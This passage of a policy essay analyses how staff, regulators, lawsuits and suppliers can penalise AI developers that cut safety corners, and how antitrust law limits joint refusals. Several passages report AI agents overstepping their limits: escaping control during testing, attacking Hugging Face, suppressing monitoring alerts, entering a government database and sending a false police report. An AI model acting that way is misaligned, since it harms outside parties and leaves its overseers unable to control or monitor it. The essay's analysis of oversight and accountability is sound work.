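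Staying is useful only if managers listen. Hubinger could criticise Anthropic publicly and keep his job, whereas Leike thought he could achieve no more at OpenAI. A researcher who can still stop a dangerous release should probably stay, but one who no longer has the resources to do safety work loses less by leaving.

Where departing staff go also matters. Suppose the offender, A, and a rival, B, each have 100 researchers, and ten move from A to B. A now has 20 fewer researchers than B, but B's larger team may advance the frontier faster. If the ten leave the industry instead, A has only ten fewer than B, and B is no faster than before. Moving to a rival hurts the offender more, but it may also increase the danger to the public.

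Staff who leave can add still more pressure by founding a new company. People who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 founded a competitor that had stronger safety commitments but also became a leader in the race. Sutskever founded another developer, Safe Superintelligence, a month after he resigned. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading scarce resources over more firms leads to more speed and less safety. Amodei acknowledges that his recruiting mechanism works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

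Staff can also punish a company for being careful. Ambitious researchers may want to work on the largest models, and staff with shares may want rapid growth. If their company pauses alone, they can threaten to join a faster one. A shared pause would weaken this threat because they would have fewer places to go.

Researchers may lose some of their power over their employers. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reports. As AI systems take over more of the research too, each departure will set a developer back less. Pacing the Frontier says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, so staff could lose much of their leverage just as the danger they warned about arrives.

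## Reporting a developer to regulators

A developer that suspects a rival of cutting corners on safety can also report it to the authorities. A state attorney general, unlike a critic or a departing researcher, can demand a company's internal documents, sue for a fine and ask a judge to order the company to stop. If the authorities act, the report leads to a penalty aimed specifically at the rival.

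### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a large developer's own safety policy legally binding. As Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it and not mislead anyone about whether they do. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Only the attorney general can sue to fine a developer for a violation, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

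Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report one to the same office, so a rival can too. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it may have counted only under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators narrowed some types of incident to cases of actual harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

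New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Registration has already opened, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must also reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A company that builds its own product on a model can file a formal complaint with regulators against the provider, while rivals that don't build on the model can only send regulators information.

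| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
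| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that California and New York rely on what developers report about themselves, while Illinois will require independent audits of developers' safety practices. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

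Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, although OpenAI and Anthropic support one (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The Federal Trade Commission can still investigate companies, and it was reportedly likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

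### Protection for staff who report

An employee is more likely than a rival to have seen a breach. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a danger to the public or a violation of the act. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, but not proof. Another firm, Steptoe, notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

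The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not have qualified. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, and the act does not protect someone who leaks to a journalist or a competitor. Other California laws give employees some additional protection.

New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law protects workers who report illegal conduct or a serious danger to the public. The EU's whistleblower rules, which also protect contractors and job applicants, have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

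If these protections work, a researcher can report corner-cutting without giving up the salary and unvested shares they would lose by resigning in protest.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman called the company's first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law.

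The framework requires safeguards to stop models with that rating from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

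The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

If the attorney general accused OpenAI of misstating its compliance, the company could rely on an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would not obviously excuse failing to take a step the framework required. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending the ambiguous passage before the release, so the law, like public criticism, gives companies some reason to promise less.

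Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or fine is publicly known. Five months later, OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face. The attack made safeguards against misalignment look more important, but it involved different models in an internal test environment, so it does not show whether OpenAI broke its framework in February.

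### Lawsuits over loss of control

Private groups cannot sue for SB 53 fines, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets them ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. One agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

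The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. They argue that developing AGI or recursive self-improvement is itself unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on this by November 13.

A freeze would work more like a compulsory shared pause than a punishment, because it would bind all five companies regardless of how careful each had been. None of the five would fall behind the others, but developers outside the lawsuit could catch up. Private plaintiffs also have to show that the practice cost them money or property, which is difficult for advocacy groups but perhaps easier for a rival that has lost sales.

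Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued only OpenAI. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models during experiments and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

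Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

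OpenAI's reply raises a difficulty, because the state's case uses some of the company's own disclosures, including an October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If openness helps prosecutors, other developers have a reason to disclose less. Lower penalties for prompt and complete disclosure could reduce this problem. However, the state disputes that OpenAI was open and accuses it of stonewalling investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

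Developers may also be unable to blame their agents. In September, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the same attack under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on a separate state law, in effect since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

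### Reports from rivals

No AI developer is publicly known to have reported another under any of these laws. A report could exist without the public hearing about it, because California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish information about incidents each year, but only in anonymous and aggregated form.

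The closest public example is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*). Musk ran a competing developer, but the case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, not a breach of a safety law.

Developers have reasons not to report each other. They seldom have evidence of what happens inside another company, and a report invites scrutiny of their own conduct. If Anthropic had reported OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have answered that an Anthropic model sent the false report to the Philadelphia police. A developer may also prefer to leave the complaint to a nonprofit or a competitor, which is second-order free riding, though filing a report takes little effort.

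A rival's motive matters less to a regulator than to the public, because an attorney general can use a subpoena to check the accusation. But investigations take time, which rivals could use up with weak reports. Suppose a regulator receives five well-founded reports a year and can investigate four. If rivals add 15 baseless reports and the regulator chooses at random, it will investigate only one of the well-founded ones on average. Requiring specific evidence would help, as would starting with reports from staff and victims, who usually have less to gain commercially.

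Companies can also seek rules that burden their competitors. In August 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 after lobbying against the original bill. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The rule could still be good, and it would bind OpenAI too.

### Comparing the fine with the gain

A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even the $10 million maximum that California's legislators dropped would have equalled less than two hours of its revenue.

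A fine deters a breach if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ profit from releasing earlier.

Detection here includes proving the breach and collecting the fine. Suppose that skipping a month of testing brings the company an extra $500 million in sales, of which $200 million is profit, and that the chance of detection is 50%. For a single violation of SB 53, the expected fine is

0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million,

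which is 400 times too small. The fine would have to be $400 million to deter the company, or the state would have to prove 400 separate violations and win the maximum for each.

The EU's maximum fine for the same company is 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is about 11 days of revenue. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $750 million. The threat would work at any chance above about 13%. But regulators do not always impose the maximum. If the company expected to pay a tenth of it, or $150 million, the threat would fail even if detection were certain.

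Fines may be the smallest part of what a developer risks. If a developer gained $200 million by skipping tests and lost the same amount for each month its next model was delayed, a court order delaying that model by two months would cost it $400 million. A 50% chance of such an order would cancel the gain without any fine. The EU can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These measures would hurt customers who rely on the model, but they would not make anybody race.

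Bonta's lawsuit could also lead to much larger penalties than SB 53 allows. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. By contrast, an order to surrender the profits from a breach is a weak deterrent on its own. In the example, a 50% chance of losing $200 million costs the company $100 million on average, so it still profits on average.

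Developers may also have to compensate victims, but a company has no financial reason to care about damage beyond the value of its assets. Shortly before its share offering, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

### Limited expertise and slow cases

David Sacks, a technology investor, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and have a reputation for slow service. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a good reply to the fear that rules would ruin the AI industry, but regulators could still lack the expertise or speed to deter corner-cutting.

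The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why expertise matters. State lawyers would have to judge how autonomous the model was, even though OpenAI itself had no definitive test. They could hire specialists, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* predicts that other states will follow California in adding staff for this work to their attorneys general's offices. SB 53 also makes their task easier because they can check whether a developer followed its own plan without deciding how safe its model is. But the plan has to be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer followed it.

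Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing facts. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find.

Speed is the harder problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena around the end of the month and sued on November 16, almost four months after the disclosure. That is quick for a lawsuit, but OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra when the subpoena arrived, and a final judgment could take years.

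Such a delay matters most to a developer that expects the race to be over before it has to pay. In the EU example, the expected fine was $750 million. If the company thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that it will still care about a fine when payment is due, the expected cost falls to $150 million, less than the $200 million it gained.

Authorities can act before a case ends. An investigation takes up managers' time from the start, and a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. The judge would need strong evidence of danger, which is hard to obtain while the developer controls most of it. But an injunction could block a risky release until the developer completes the missing tests. A fine for a model already on sale gives the developer less reason to complete them.

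## Withholding access and partnerships, and the limits set by competition law

A regulator may need months to bring a case against a developer that cuts corners on safety, but a supplier can stop serving that developer within days. Every developer depends on other companies and on government customers, any of which could refuse to deal with it until it fixes its safety practices. Like the trade bans in some treaties, such a refusal penalizes the offending developer without requiring anyone to race.

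| What a developer needs | Who could refuse it | What the refuser would lose | How the offender could cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nvidia and other chip designers | Little, while demand exceeds supply | Keep using the chips it has, or design its own |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | A very large customer | Move to another provider, which may take months |
| Distribution | App stores, phone makers, business software companies | Commission and some customers' goodwill | Sell through its own website |
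| Other developers' models | Competing developers | Sales | Use another model or a reseller |
| Government contracts | Government agencies | A useful product | Sell to other customers |
| Shared safety information | Other developers | The offender's information in return | Look for the same dangers alone |

Withholding safety information is the worst of these penalties, because it makes the offender's models more dangerous. Some developers already don't receive the information that several large companies share through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum does not include SpaceXAI (the merged SpaceX and xAI) or any startups, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

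### Who loses more from a refusal

A refusal hurts the offender more than the refuser if the refuser can easily find another customer and the offender cannot easily find another supplier. Suppose a cloud company earns $30 million a year in profit from renting computers to a developer, which uses them to earn $100 million. If another customer would pay almost as much, the cloud company might lose only $2 million by refusing. If the developer's best alternative would let it earn only $70 million, it loses $30 million, 15 times as much.

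But the developer loses nothing if another provider offers the same service at the same price. And if the cloud company has idle computers, it has no customer to replace the developer and loses the full $30 million.

The loss also has to exceed what the developer gained. In the earlier example, a company with revenue of $50 billion made an extra $200 million in profit by skipping a month of testing. Losing $30 million a year would take almost seven years to cancel that gain. If a serious shortage of computing reduced sales by a tenth, and 40% of those lost sales would have been profit, the company would lose $2 billion a year, which would cancel the gain in about five weeks.

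Cloud companies could punish a developer severely by cutting off its computing power, but some would reduce the value of their own investments by doing so. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and access to Claude

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude 3 models that it sold to Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding assistant. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

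Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude for commercial reasons unrelated to Windsurf's safety work. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) notes that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time.

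Windsurf soon found other companies that could supply the Claude 3 models, but not the new Claude 4 models, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. A developer can enforce a refusal more easily for its newest model, before resellers offer it. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what remained and announced that Windsurf's users had Claude again. A supplier can evidently restore access about as quickly as it removes it.

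Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had also revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before GPT-5 launched, although its terms prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's models and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. This dispute was about competition too, and OpenAI could fall back on its own models.

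However, Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Any refusal of access meant to improve safety should include the same exception, because developers sometimes find faults in each other's models that the maker has missed.

The US government's purchasing agency briefly held back from xAI after a public failure. Wired reported that the agency had planned to announce a deal with xAI in the summer of 2025, and that employees believed officials had dropped it because Grok had praised Hitler. The agency signed a deal in September anyway. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million within a week of the incident, so one agency's hesitation can't have cost the company much.

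### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used the same kind of penalty in 2026 against Anthropic, which wanted to keep restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

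In February, after the negotiations failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. The designation went much further than ending a contract, because it also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on how to use AI.

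On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

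Amodei refused to give way. The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, about a quarter of one percent of what it raised when it sold shares in November. The damage to its reputation and to its sales to contractors may have been larger. A smaller developer that depended on military work might have dropped its restrictions.

The majority's reasoning also raises a problem for any supplier that wants to punish customers by withdrawing service. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic partly because the company could change its product to enforce its own limits. A cloud company or developer that threatens to cut off careless customers could worry its careful ones too, and they may respond by dividing their business among several suppliers, which would weaken each supplier's threat.

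### Why suppliers can't simply refuse together

Suppose three cloud companies could each supply a careless developer. If only one refuses, the developer can buy from the other two and may hardly notice. Those two are second-order free riders, meaning that they leave the punishing to others, and they gain a customer by doing so.

American developers already face a similar problem with distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. In 2026, several disclosed that Chinese companies had gained access deceptively and done this on an industrial scale. A White House official said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If several American companies have comparable models, a company shut out of one can distill another.

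The three cloud companies could solve the problem by agreeing not to serve the developer. In the United States, that would be a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with another business. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering the justification.

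The Supreme Court once treated most group boycotts as illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it indicated that this rule generally applies only when the participants have market power or control something their target needs to compete. A group of leading cloud companies could easily fit that description. Courts usually judge other joint refusals under the fuller "rule of reason" analysis, and the participants can still lose.

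A company that acts alone has far more freedom. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court has recognised a company's general right to choose its customers, as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Anthropic, for example, did not need anyone's agreement to drop Windsurf. *Aspen Skiing* (1985) is an exception. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains lost that case after it stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The court has since described the case as close to the limit of what the law forbids.

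The legality of cutting off a developer therefore depends heavily on whether the companies agreed to do it. If three cloud companies read the same evaluator's report and each decides independently to drop the developer, they have probably done nothing illegal. They have agreed to a boycott if their executives first promise one another that nobody will take the business. But without that promise, each company has to worry that the others will take the customer and that dropping the developer will achieve nothing.

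Felstead (2026) identifies the same conflict in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors. These steps also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement, and an agreement to limit output may be illegal per se. Felstead thinks an arrangement would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with an auditor who decides when to pause, though one company's failed test would still restrict the others. Companies that let an auditor decide whom they refuse to deal with would face the same difficulty.

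### Safety as a defence

American courts have not been receptive to the argument that restricting competition protects the public, which is the defence companies accused of an illegal boycott would naturally offer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the association could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

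An older case, *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), comes closer to punishing a careless developer. Dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the designers even assuming the copying was unlawful, and objected to a private group trying and punishing offenders. A group of AI companies that judged a rival's safety work and then cut off its access to computing power would look rather similar.

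In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas burners complained that an industry association had tested its product and refused to approve it, and that gas companies would not supply gas to anyone who used it. The association said it tested for safety, but the manufacturer claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. An AI developer could make the same complaint if it failed a safety test that its rivals had helped design.

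Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the damages if they are wrong, since a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. If a boycott cost a developer $300 million and a court found it illegal, the participants could owe $900 million, even if the developer had cut corners.

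Competition law does not discourage retaliation in kind in the same way. If a company sees a rival skip its tests and responds by rushing out its own model, it is competing harder. This form of punishment is therefore the least likely to violate antitrust law, even though it endangers the public most.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Even public support for slowing down can lead to an antitrust case. On September 18, 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claimed the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

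According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Amodei published his plan for pacing. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI, but the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

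Public praise for a competitor's idea is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman and Musk could approve of pacing without promising to pace, and the companies later took different steps at different times. A detailed agreement with penalties for breaking it would be much easier to challenge in court. The lawsuit therefore gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague, even though vague plans are harder to enforce.

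Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing that the government did not have to take part in safety talks between developers but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before starting work. Both can be right, because OpenAI can test its own models more carefully without anyone's permission, but a promise to join others in refusing to deal with a careless developer is legally much riskier.

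Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, though he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

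### What Congress could permit

On July 23, before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security risks, including biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and systems that escape human oversight. Semafor later reported that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

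The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information and help one another with these risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI if they first notify the Justice Department.

The exemption for sharing information explicitly does not permit boycotts. It could still shorten the detection lag, because developers could warn each other about a dangerous model. Each could then decide alone whether to keep dealing with its maker.

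It is less clear whether the exemption for delays and limits covers boycotts, since the sentence that excludes boycotts does not mention that exemption. Companies might argue that jointly denying a careless developer access to their models limits the use of AI. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial, which would be hard for competitors who stood to win the developer's customers. Even if they succeeded, the attorney general could ask a court to stop them by showing that the refusal was likely to increase overall risk.

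Just Security's article, whose writers helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, argues that these conditions make abuse very unlikely. The conditions also make the exemption less useful for punishment, because a company considering a joint refusal would know it might have to prove its motives in court years later.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from regulators would be enough. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another thought regulators should not weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and the Professional Engineers case may forbid it. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

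The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and have been working on new ones. Guidance could reassure companies that federal officials will not sue them over a particular arrangement. But it would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs filed the September lawsuit.

### Refusals that a government orders

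A government can avoid much of this legal trouble by making the refusal compulsory. Suppose a law required cloud companies to stop serving any developer that failed an independent safety audit. The companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, as Felstead notes of a compulsory pause. The law would also end the free riding, because no cloud company it covered could profit by taking on a developer the others had dropped.

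Governments can also act quickly. In 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which lasted 18 days. The administration was worried about the models' capabilities, not about corner-cutting, but the case suggests that a government could restrict access soon after a breach and lift the restriction once the developer had fixed the problem.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger of giving officials this power without a clear standard. They could use it against a developer that refuses to remove a safeguard as easily as against one that skips safety tests. A law could reduce that danger by specifying which safety failures justify using the power, requiring evidence from outside the government, and letting the developer appeal quickly.

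Established companies might still use such a law against smaller competitors, as some have done with a safety standard. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring who recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal to approve them failed by four votes. The steel companies raised concerns about the safety of plastic, but they also wanted to keep their market. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of them.

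Suppliers' refusal to provide computing would especially hurt small AI developers, which rent most of theirs. Google has its own chips and data centres, so a refusal by other suppliers would hardly hurt it, even if its models were more dangerous than a startup's. Proving that they are careful would also take a larger share of small developers' revenue. A $10 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a startup with sales of $50 million, but 0.02% for a developer with sales of $50 billion. Congress could exempt small developers, as New York's RAISE Act does, unless their models reach a dangerous level of capability.

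The Schiff-Banks bill has a further weakness for smaller companies because it would keep secret the notices that companies send to the Justice Department. This protects sensitive security information, but a startup might lose its customers before learning that larger rivals had agreed to restrict its access.
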